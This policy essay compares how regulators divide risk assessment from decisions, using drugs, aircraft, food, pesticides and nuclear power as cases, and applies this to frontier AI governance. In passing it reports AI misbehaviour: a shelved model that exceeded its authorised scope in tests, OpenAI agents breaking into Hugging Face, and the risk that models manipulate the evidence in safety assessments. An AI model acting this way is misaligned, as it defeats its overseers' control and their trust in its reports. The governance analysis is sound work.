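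In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli made a similar complaint about the 2012 paper, saying that its data contained clear errors and that it left out other obvious explanations for the pattern. When they corrected for both, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist with an interest in defending the agency, though that doesn't make the criticism wrong.

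It is well established that approvals bunch before deadlines, but not that this causes harm. If it does, that is an argument against tight deadlines more than against having one body both assess and decide. A separate assessor can also face a tight deadline, as the proposed National Science Council would have.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The FAA sets safety standards for aircraft, checks whether a design meets them, and issues the certificate a manufacturer needs. Formally, it combines assessment and decision as fully as the FDA does, but manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. The law lets the FAA authorise people outside the government to make findings on its behalf. The agency has too few engineers to check every requirement for every design, and the people who best understand a new system usually work for the company building it.

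Many of the company employees who do certification work for the FAA used to answer directly to the agency. In 2005 the FAA introduced a system, which Boeing later joined, under which it authorises companies to run their own certification units. Each company chooses, pays and manages its unit's members. An engineer in the unit may therefore have to tell the FAA that a part doesn't meet the required standards while her managers are waiting to sell the aircraft.

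The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered the software repeatedly on two flights. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed both the company and the regulator. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to an MCAS malfunction within seconds, but in a 2012 simulator session, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds and described the outcome as catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this, but none told the agency. Boeing also played down the novelty of MCAS, which helped it avoid expensive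 extra pilot training.

The House committee also found that FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's own specialists and sided with Boeing, for example over how well the MAX's rudder cables were protected from engine debris. Those cases come closer to the classic objection to combining assessment and decision, since the specialists who judged the risk and the managers who wanted to proceed worked for the same agency.

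Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. A separate panel appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was broadly sound. US passenger airlines had also gone more than nine years without a major crash before the first MAX accident, while the FAA was delegating heavily. Delegation alone therefore can't explain what went wrong. With MCAS, however, the FAA relied on Boeing to point out the information that should have led the agency to examine Boeing's work more closely.

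Congress changed the system in December 2020 but did not abolish it. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act:

- The FAA must individually approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and give them advisers whom they can contact directly.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, and companies face penalties if managers interfere with employees doing certification work.
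- The FAA must check a company's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates findings on critical design features.

These changes address the failure to report the simulator result, but the employees still depend on Boeing for their careers. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the Act said Boeing's reorganised unit still left room for retaliation, including through decisions about pay.

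### Britain's food agency

The UK's Food Standards Agency took over much of the European Food Safety Authority's work after Brexit. The government initially described its plan as a copy of the European system. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard's *Brexit* (2018), a minister said the independent agency would assess risks and ministers would decide what to do about them.

But the Food Standards Agency also recommends what ministers should do about products that need authorisation, and it can act on its own in other areas, such as advice to consumers. In 2023, it cut its recommended daily limit for CBD, a cannabis extract sold in oils and drinks, from 70 milligrams to 10 after outside experts reviewed new evidence. It didn't need a minister's approval to change that advice, and it left the products on sale.

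The Food Standards Agency (2020) told its board that it had clearly separated its assessment and management functions. It doubled the size of its Risk Assessment Unit and expanded its outside groups to include more than 100 independent experts, according to Food Manufacture's *Food Standards Agency boosts food safety risk analysis* (2020). Under the agency's *Food and Feed Safety Risk Analysis Process*, staff define the scope of an assessment at the start, and decision-makers then receive the finished assessment alongside evidence on other legitimate factors.

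One criticism is that this arrangement has a weak legal basis. According to research summarised by the Food Standards Agency, British law defines the agency's role less strongly than EU law defines the European authority's. Ministers also have more discretion to amend food law through secondary legislation, which could reduce scrutiny. Separating assessment from decision-making within the agency doesn't protect it from either problem.

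### France moves pesticide decisions to its assessor

In July 2015, France transferred the authorisation of pesticide products from its agriculture ministry to ANSES, the food, environmental and workplace safety agency that already assessed them (ANSES, 2015). ANSES still grants and withdraws authorisations, and also monitors the effects of pesticides already in use, according to its *Rapport d'activité thématique 2025* (2026).

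ANSES has one directorate that evaluates products and another that handles applications and prepares decisions. The officials who issue an authorisation therefore do not also write the scientific evaluation, but both directorates work for the same agency.

The transfer gave ANSES some protection from ministers. In early 2023 it moved to withdraw the main uses of S-metolachlor, a weedkiller whose breakdown products had contaminated groundwater. The agriculture minister publicly asked the agency to reconsider, but it went ahead. Under the old system, his ministry would have made the decision.

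After three case studies of disputed expertise, ANSES's own Scientific Council recommended a stronger separation between assessment and management. Inf'OGM, a French publication critical of genetically modified crops, reports that the council also worried that ANSES may have to relax its usual rules to meet urgent requests, such as giving a group of experts time to work through all the available data, and that this can make its findings fragile.

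ANSES's ethics committee found that the government had not given the agency enough staff or suitable structures to consider a product's economic and social effects, as authorising it can require. Most critics of integration worry that a decider's priorities will distort the science. At ANSES, scientists may also have to make a broader decision without the evidence for it, and so decide by default on toxicity alone.

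Notre Affaire à Tous (2023) and four other environmental groups sued the French state over deficiencies in how it assesses and authorises pesticides. In 2025 an appeal court in Paris found the state at fault for not evaluating products against the latest scientific knowledge, and ordered it to re-examine authorisations. The ruling concerned the content of the evaluations, and moving the final decision to another body would not by itself have improved them.

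An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, proposed giving authorisations back to the agriculture ministry, on the grounds that the separation inside ANSES was unclear. That would put assessment and decision in different bodies again, but the deciding body would be a ministry responsible for supporting farmers, who often want the products that ANSES restricts.

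### Separating regulation from promotion

The United States created a similar conflict in 1954, when a law made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging a civilian nuclear industry and regulating its safety. In the mid-1960s, the commission sponsored a study of reactor accidents that pointed to worse consequences than an earlier study had, and it kept the new study from the public until 1973. Its reactor development division, which wanted to build new types of reactor, also controlled much of the money for safety research.

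The conflict became public during hearings on emergency cooling systems that began in 1972. Scientists at the Atomic Energy Commission's own laboratories questioned whether the systems would work in an accident, and some said their superiors had discouraged them from expressing doubts. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and a research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy took over developing nuclear technology.

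Congress removed a reason for the nuclear regulator to want a favourable risk estimate, but it did not separate risk assessment from risk management. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still both estimates the risks of a reactor and decides whether to license it.

The reform also didn't change attitudes immediately, because many staff had come from the old commission. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced regulation. The FAA had a similar experience. Congress removed promotion of the aviation industry from the agency's mission in 1996, two decades before it certified the 737 MAX.

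A regulator with no duty to promote an industry may be too cautious, because the public will blame it for an accident but seldom for a plant that nobody builds. Supporters of nuclear power have long accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of being too cautious. In 2024 Congress told the commission to revise its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy.

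### When integration works

Agencies that both assess and decide seem to work best when they can refuse approval and check a company's evidence themselves. The FDA can do both for most drugs. The FAA could have refused to certify Boeing's 737 MAX, but it didn't know enough about the plane's MCAS flight-control software to see why it should. More authority would not have helped, but more engineers with direct access to Boeing's test results might have.

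It also matters whether people outside the agency can learn of internal disagreements. An integrated agency can overrule its specialists for good reasons, such as when patients with a fatal disease are willing to take a risk that a statistician would not recommend. But if the agency doesn't record the specialists' view separately, outsiders can't tell such a decision from a weak assessment. The FDA's advisory committees help because they vote in public, though only when the agency convenes them.

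Separating assessors from decision-makers within an agency is less useful against pressures that affect the whole agency, such as a shortage of staff, dependence on one large company or a duty to promote the industry. Moving the assessors to a separate body may not remove those pressures either. For example, a separate assessor would also have missed the danger if Boeing had withheld the same simulator result from it.

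If a government gave one body the power to assess frontier models and block their release, the body would therefore need enough technical staff to rerun developers' tests and look for problems the developers had not reported. Without that staff, it would have to rely on the developers' own employees, as the FAA did with Boeing, and its approval could make a model look more thoroughly checked than it was.

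## Who assesses frontier AI risk today, and who decides?

In the United States, Britain and the European Union, the developers of frontier models assess their own models and decide whether to release them. They don't need the kind of official approval that drug companies and aircraft makers must get before selling a product. Government and international bodies also carry out assessments, but most of them can't require a developer to do anything. The table shows the main arrangements at the end of 2026.

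| Assessor | Decider | Legal basis | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff and its Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership, with board oversight | Company policy | Leadership can release, restrict or shelve a model |
| Anthropic's internal experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes also the board and a trust | Company policy | The deciders can release, restrict or shelve a model |
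| UK AISI | The developer | None; developers give access voluntarily | None |
| CAISI and other US agencies | The developer | Executive order of 2 June 2026, which is voluntary for developers | None under the order |
| EU AI Office, with a scientific panel that can raise alerts | European Commission, of which the AI Office is part | AI Act | No approval before release, but the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
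| Developers, who report to state officials | The developer | Laws in California and, from January 2027, New York | None, but states can fine developers that break the reporting rules |
| Outside auditors under the White House accord | The developer | Voluntary agreement | None |
| International AI Safety Report and UN scientific panel | Any government that chooses to act | International mandates | None |

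### OpenAI's advisory group

OpenAI's staff test new models in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. They begin with automated tests they can repeat often, then use slower, more detailed ones to check the results. The Safety Advisory Group, a team of safety leaders from different parts of the company, then judges whether the model has reached one of two capability thresholds. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" threshold could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the "Critical" threshold could create new ones.

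Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High-capability model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI releases it. A Critical-capability model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. The advisory group reviews the safeguards and can recommend going ahead, testing further or strengthening the protections. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees that decision, and the board can reverse it.

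The advisory group's members can estimate how much risk the safeguards leave, but when they call that amount "sufficiently" small, they are also judging what risk is acceptable. The FDA's advisory committees make similar judgements, but they vote in public, so researchers could count how often the FDA went against them. Nobody outside OpenAI can count how often the company goes against its advisory group.

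OpenAI may release a model even after giving it the highest risk rating, Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first Critical model. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards. In November the company gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for security work, and released it to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI had used the model to help develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Customers want the same ability that led to the Critical rating, so OpenAI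 had to decide whom to trust with it.

OpenAI's leadership can change the company's safety framework as well as apply it. The second version dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after Astra came close to the Critical threshold.

### Anthropic's risk reports

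Anthropic assesses its models together in a risk report that it publishes every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The procedure comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues look for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans to develop or deploy models.

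This strongly integrates risk assessment with decision-making, because the people who want to act on a finding also decide whether it is good enough. The policy partly makes up for this by requiring them to send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the board. If an expert objected to a conclusion and the chief executive kept it anyway, the board should be able to see the objection.

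The board and the trust normally receive the report after the two executives have approved it, but the board and the trust must approve it themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on what rival companies are doing. Suppose a competitor to Heron, the invented model, already gave criminals the same help with cyberattacks. Heron's developer could argue that releasing Heron would make little difference, even if it thought the total risk from such models was far too high. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic can call the industry's level of risk unacceptable in these reports and proceed anyway.

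On paper, the reports separate risk assessment from decisions well. Anthropic has to describe the evidence and estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, then explain separately whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a review by Claude, the company's own AI model, of one of the report's assessments. Anthropic warns in its policy that future models might do much of the research behind a risk assessment and be able to manipulate the evidence, so a favourable review from Claude should not count for much.

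#### Who judges whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold?

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. The second test requires estimating how fast the field would have moved without AI's help, which nobody can observe. In February 2026, under an earlier version of this threshold, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out required more subjective judgements than it would like.

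METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the August report's section on this risk. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic later stated in a share-offering document that it had not found that any current model exceeded the threshold and was still evaluating the data.

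The disagreement matters because Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a risk report if it concludes that a model has crossed this threshold and the public version omits important information. The company's own finding therefore helps determine whether outsiders must review its work. The trust can also demand a review, and must approve the choice of reviewer. Anthropic invited METR in without waiting until a review was required, but kept the right to redact METR's account. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that "we redacted a lot", as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

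Anthropic's position may have changed since. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report from November that the company had activated part of its policy, but the article is a short AI-written summary and therefore weak evidence. Soon afterwards, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed the first stage of training the company's next model from November to January. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, he called this a precaution and said that no incident or well-founded concern had prompted it. A decider can evidently delay training without an adverse finding, just as OpenAI went ahead with models it had rated Critical.

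### What a bank would do differently

Banks have a more formal way of separating these jobs within one company. The managers who lend or trade choose to take the risk, earn money from it and answer for the losses. A chief risk officer measures the risk and challenges those managers. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, advises that this officer should not run any business that brings in revenue or double as another senior executive. It also wants the board to approve the officer's dismissal and the bank to disclose it. In the United States, the chief risk officer of a large bank must report to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive.

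OpenAI's advisory group has some of this distance, since its members work on safety, but its recommendations go to executives whose business depends on releasing models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more power than a typical chief risk officer, because the policy makes the officer responsible for approving relevant development and deployment decisions. But the procedures don't specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, and the governance rules don't prevent the officer from holding another executive job. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the role to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who took over from McCandlish, then its chief technology officer. Both men knew the models well, which is useful in an assessor, but a bank following the Basel advice would not make its head of trading the chief risk officer.

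The banks' record is mixed. Lehman Brothers had a chief risk officer, but management exceeded its risk limits and raised some of them before the firm collapsed in 2008. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022 and failed in March 2023. Its managers had ignored problems that were visible well before the vacancy, so filling the job sooner might not have saved the bank.

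AI developers set their own limits, as Lehman did. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026, and changed its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. It had reasonable grounds for some of these changes. One revision, for example, clarified that doubling the speed of AI progress did not mean doubling researchers' productivity. The board must approve such changes after consulting the trust, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose them.

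### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said OpenAI did so because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. An AI agent with that fault might be told to repair one server but also change the settings on another. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November account of the checks it makes during research, before internal use and before public release, refers to holding the model back.

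GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public example of a developer stopping a release because of its own finding. OpenAI's published thresholds did not obviously require it to do so. The High and Critical thresholds describe what a model is able to do, whereas Astra's reported fault was that it did things nobody had authorised. OpenAI's leaders seem to have judged for themselves what risk was acceptable, beyond checking a score against a limit.

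Outsiders could see that October passed without a release, but they could verify little else. To confirm the reason, they would need the test results, the rate at which the model exceeded its scope and the advisory group's recommendation, all of which OpenAI controls. They would also need to know how much other concerns influenced the decision. OpenAI was already under pressure over agents that had escaped its control, and a faulty product might have been bad for business even if it wasn't dangerous. Still, these gaps give little reason to doubt OpenAI's explanation, since a company gains little by announcing that its new model disobeys instructions.

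A larger problem is that outsiders are more likely to learn about warnings that executives accept than warnings they reject. Customers and journalists are likely to notice a cancelled release, but if executives reject a warning, the model appears on schedule and the disagreement may never become public. One shelved model therefore can't show how often OpenAI's leaders follow their assessors' advice. OpenAI has since brought in four outside organisations to examine its models and safeguards from within, as its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November. Independent witnesses may therefore be present the next time executives receive such a warning.

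### Britain tests models but doesn't license them

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the government's science and technology department. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and said at the time that it would not be a regulator and would not declare any system safe. UK AISI tests models for dangerous capabilities and tries to get around their safeguards, sometimes before release, and shares the results with the developer. Developers give it access voluntarily.

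Neither the European Food Safety Authority nor UK AISI makes regulatory decisions. The Authority sends its opinions to the European Commission, which makes the decisions. UK AISI's findings may inform ministers, but only the company that built the model can act on them before release, so that company decides whether to release it.

### America's 30 days

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The order reflects concern about hacking, and national security agencies can get early access to the models with the strongest cyber capabilities. But participation is voluntary, and the government cannot use the order to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order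 Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Under the order, Heron's developer could submit the model on 1 March, receive an alarming assessment on 20 March and still put it on sale on 31 March.

The White House finalised the framework for this testing in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders couldn't tell what the government was testing for or what it would count as a bad result. Even if the assessors had written instructions for filling gaps in the evidence, nobody else could check whether they had followed those instructions.

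The main civilian assessor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce, hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of CAISI's parent institute has been filling in. The government has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

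CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press article published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI was no longer publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. The article cites two unnamed former officials who said the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget.

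The former officials' account is hard to check, and an informal reporting line doesn't prove that anyone has changed a finding. The end of publication is better established and probably matters more. Outsiders could see that the EPA had halted its formaldehyde assessment, but if CAISI's results stay inside the government, outsiders won't be able to tell a suppressed finding from a test that never took place.

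The administration has set up a Super Intelligence Force, to be led by senior officials, to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its announcement on 4 October, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The force's job includes keeping America ahead in AI, so it combines assessing risk with promoting an industry, as the Atomic Energy Commission once did for nuclear power.

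### The EU can evaluate a model and restrict it

In the European Union, unlike with food, one institution can evaluate a general-purpose AI model and then act on the result, because the EU AI Office, which supervises these models, is part of the European Commission. Under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on these models began on 2 August 2026.

Article 68 of the Act adds a separate group of assessors, a scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission chooses members for their expertise. They must be independent of AI developers, declare their interests publicly and take no instructions from anyone. They advise the AI Office on which models pose systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole EU market or society, and help it develop methods for testing models.

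The panel can also start a case. If it suspected that Heron posed a concrete and identifiable risk across the EU, it could send the AI Office a reasoned alert under Article 90. The AI Office could then demand documents from Heron's developer under Article 91. Under Article 92 it could evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and could ask for access to the source code. If the evaluation raised a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission could use Article 93 to request safeguards or, where necessary, to have Heron restricted, withdrawn or recalled. A developer that refused would risk a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever was higher.

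These powers mostly apply after release. The developer does not need the AI Office's permission to release Heron, so the model could be on sale for months while officials requested documents and arranged access. If the developer had let people download Heron, withdrawing it would not remove the copies from their computers.

The panel has less influence over the final decision than the EU's food scientists had in the titanium dioxide case. An alert about an AI model allows the Commission to investigate but doesn't oblige it to. But the AI Office can open an evaluation without waiting for the panel, and it can decide what to test, so it doesn't have to rely on the developer's evidence. This is one of the advantages the FDA has over a purely advisory body. It's unclear whether the AI Office has enough skilled staff to use that advantage, and its enforcement powers are too new to have much of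 a record.

### State laws and the White House accord

American states regulate developers' disclosures more than their releases. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. They must send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

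The law doesn't require large developers to hire an outside auditor, and it lets them decide how much risk is acceptable. California could sue Heron's developer for publishing a misleading account of its test results, but the developer would probably be complying with the law if it accurately reported a frightening result and released Heron anyway. The law does much more to keep reported findings accurate than to protect the public from a bad decision, although having to publish a frightening result may make an executive more cautious.

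New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. It creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers. The office will gain experience with the companies but will not license their models.

Developers can prepare for several laws at once. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a single process for the catastrophic risks in California's law and the systemic risks in the EU's. It covers models that OpenAI has released, but covers models in internal use only when the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. Having a single process is convenient for the company and may spread the stricter law's requirements to other places. But the European Commission may use the assessment to restrict a model, whereas California's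 officials mainly check that it exists and isn't false.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 relies entirely on the companies. Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the one-page document, which commits the companies to four layers of control. The first is a set of safeguards that monitor models during training and use and keep them from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that the safeguards work, an outside auditor examines the company, and the board provides oversight.

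On paper, this resembles how a bank has different people take risks, check them and audit the checks. But regulators examine banks and can punish them, whereas the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "self-policing", and by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News. The auditors will have no power over release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the June executive order, objects to accepting important claims about AI on "institutional faith". Until someone publishes the results, trusting a one-page promise of an audit requires a good deal of that faith.

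### International bodies that don't recommend policy

Two international groups assess the risks of AI for governments in general. One writes the *International AI Safety Report*, which came out of the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the group, and about 30 countries have nominated experts to advise it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause and how well safeguards work, but it does not recommend policies.

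The UN General Assembly created a second group, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Its annual reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a formula similar to the UN climate panel's. The reports feed into a separate meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss what to do.

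Both groups separate assessment from decision more strictly than any of the companies or national bodies. This makes it easier for governments with very different policies to accept the same account of the evidence, but it also distances the groups from particular releases. Neither is responsible for testing new models before the public gets them, and both depend heavily on evidence that developers and other researchers have already published. A minister can learn from a yearly report that AI has become better at finding security flaws, but the report will usually arrive too late to inform the decision on whether to release the model behind that improvement.

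## What should an assessor's finding oblige the decider to do?

The effect of a finding depends on the law that applies to it as much as on who made it. Neither UK AISI nor the European Food Safety Authority can ban anything. A company can ignore an alarming test result from UK AISI, but the Authority's opinion on titanium dioxide left the European Commission little choice.

Private advice constrains the decider least. When UK AISI tells a developer about a weakness, the developer may or may not fix it, and outsiders may never learn which. This can still help, because engineers usually want to know about weaknesses in their safeguards and may show more to a tester who won't publish. Publishing the advice makes it more embarrassing to ignore, but only if someone with influence over the decider reads it. OSHA didn't act on most of NIOSH's recommendations for years, although they were public.

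A stronger obligation is a duty to respond, under which the decider can still refuse to follow the finding but must do so publicly and give reasons. The panel of scientists that American industry proposed in 1979 would have worked roughly this way.

A finding can also trigger another body's power to act, as an alert from the EU's scientific panel on AI can. Finally, if the assessor has a veto, the product stays off the market until the assessor agrees. That makes the assessor a decider too, so assessment and decision are no longer organisationally separate.

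Tying a finding more tightly to a decision probably also changes how people write the finding. An adviser can simply write that she is 70% sure of a problem. But if that sentence could keep a product worth billions off the market, the company's lawyers will challenge the 70%, and next time she may choose her words with them in mind.

### A board that can only recommend

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes, derailments and other transport accidents, then recommends ways to prevent more of them. It can't write a rule, ground an aircraft or fine anyone.

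The National Transportation Safety Board started work in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, which also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency the board most often had to criticise. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner in flight, and the board recommended that the FAA require changes to the door and to the vents in the cabin floor. The FAA let the manufacturer deal with the door through voluntary notices to airlines. In March 1974 the same type of door failed on another DC-10 near Paris, killing all 346 people aboard. Later that year Congress passed a law removing the board from the department.

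The same law created the duty to respond. The Secretary of Transportation must answer each of the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days and say whether the department will adopt it fully, partly or not at all. The Secretary must also give a timetable for whatever the department will adopt and reasons for whatever it won't. The board publishes and grades the replies, and it can keep a recommendation open for decades if it finds the response unacceptable.

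By the board's own count, recipients have acted favourably on more than 80% of the roughly 15,000 recommendations it has issued. That is a good record for a body with no power to compel anyone, but the figure somewhat overstates its success. A new line in a training manual counts as much as a redesigned fuel tank, and action taken decades late still counts. The board may also avoid recommending things it expects everyone to reject. The legal duty to reply can't explain the whole record, because it covers the Transportation Department, not the airlines, manufacturers and states that receive many of the recommendations.

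A decider can resist an assessor's recommendation for decades, as happened with automatic train control. From 1969 the board called for technology that automatically stops a train when its driver misses a signal, but railways and their regulator objected to the cost. Congress required the technology in 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people, and railways finished installing it at the end of 2020.

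The board also makes its recommendations after an accident has happened, an advantage that an AI assessor usually lacks. Nobody disputes that the door came off, and an official who refuses the recommendation knows that a second accident would make the refusal look terrible. A warning about an unreleased model is a forecast. If criminals later use the model in an attack, investigators may never find out which model they used, so a developer that rejected the warning may never face the consequences.

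The deadline for replying would also need to change. Ninety days suits a regulator that takes years to write a rule, but a new AI model could have millions of users by then. A useful duty to respond would require the developer to reply before release, and would require someone to judge whether the reply answers the finding.

### Five American proposals and two hard cases

The American proposals of 2026 cover most of the range between a duty to respond and a veto. OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, on 2 June. Eight days later, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) described several ways for a government to block or deter dangerous models, without settling on one.

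The other three are bills in the House of Representatives. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) in July. The AI Kill Switch Act appeared the same week, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. None of the three was law at the start of December, and any that Congress hasn't passed by early January will lapse.

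Two invented cases show the differences. In one, an assessor estimates a 3% chance each year that criminals will use Heron in a single attack that causes more than $1 billion in damage, and recommends selling it only to vetted customers. The developer accepts the test scores but puts the chance at 0.3%, because it expects its safeguards to stop nearly everyone who tries. In the other, the assessor reaches its deadline with the hacking tests done and the biological weapons tests half finished.

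| Proposal | The developer disputes an adverse finding | The evaluation is unfinished at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | It can release Heron but must publish the finding and its response | It can release Heron without penalty |
| FRONTIER Act | It can release Heron unless the Secretary of Commerce issues an emergency order | Release does not wait for an assessment |
| Anthropic's option | An agency can seek fines or restrictions on the strength of the evaluator's finding | An agency can treat the evaluator's lack of time as a violation |
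| American AI Security Act | It generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations first | It can release Heron, after one possible extension |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security could shut Heron down | Homeland Security could shut Heron down |

### When the developer disagrees

Under OpenAI's blueprint, Heron would go on sale with two public estimates of the risk, the government's 3% and the developer's 0.3%. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. It would recommend safeguards, but its job would be "not to approve or block deployments". CAISI's role would be close to the NTSB's, except that OpenAI doesn't specify who decides if the developer's response is good enough, or whether the developer must respond before release, so customers could be using Heron before anyone reads why its developer rejected the advice.

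The published finding might have more force in court. OpenAI proposes keeping developers accountable for severe harms, with no blanket protection from lawsuits. A victim's lawyer could then use a government estimate that turned out to be right as evidence against the developer. American law bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in damages suits, partly so that companies will be frank with investigators. Without a similar rule for CAISI's findings, Heron's developer would have less reason to be frank with CAISI.

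The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on audits. Large developers would pay for a yearly check on whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed verifier to assess their precautions continuously. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that determines a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. An order based on a preliminary determination would last up to 45 days, and one based on a full written finding up to 90, after which the Secretary would need a fresh finding to renew it.

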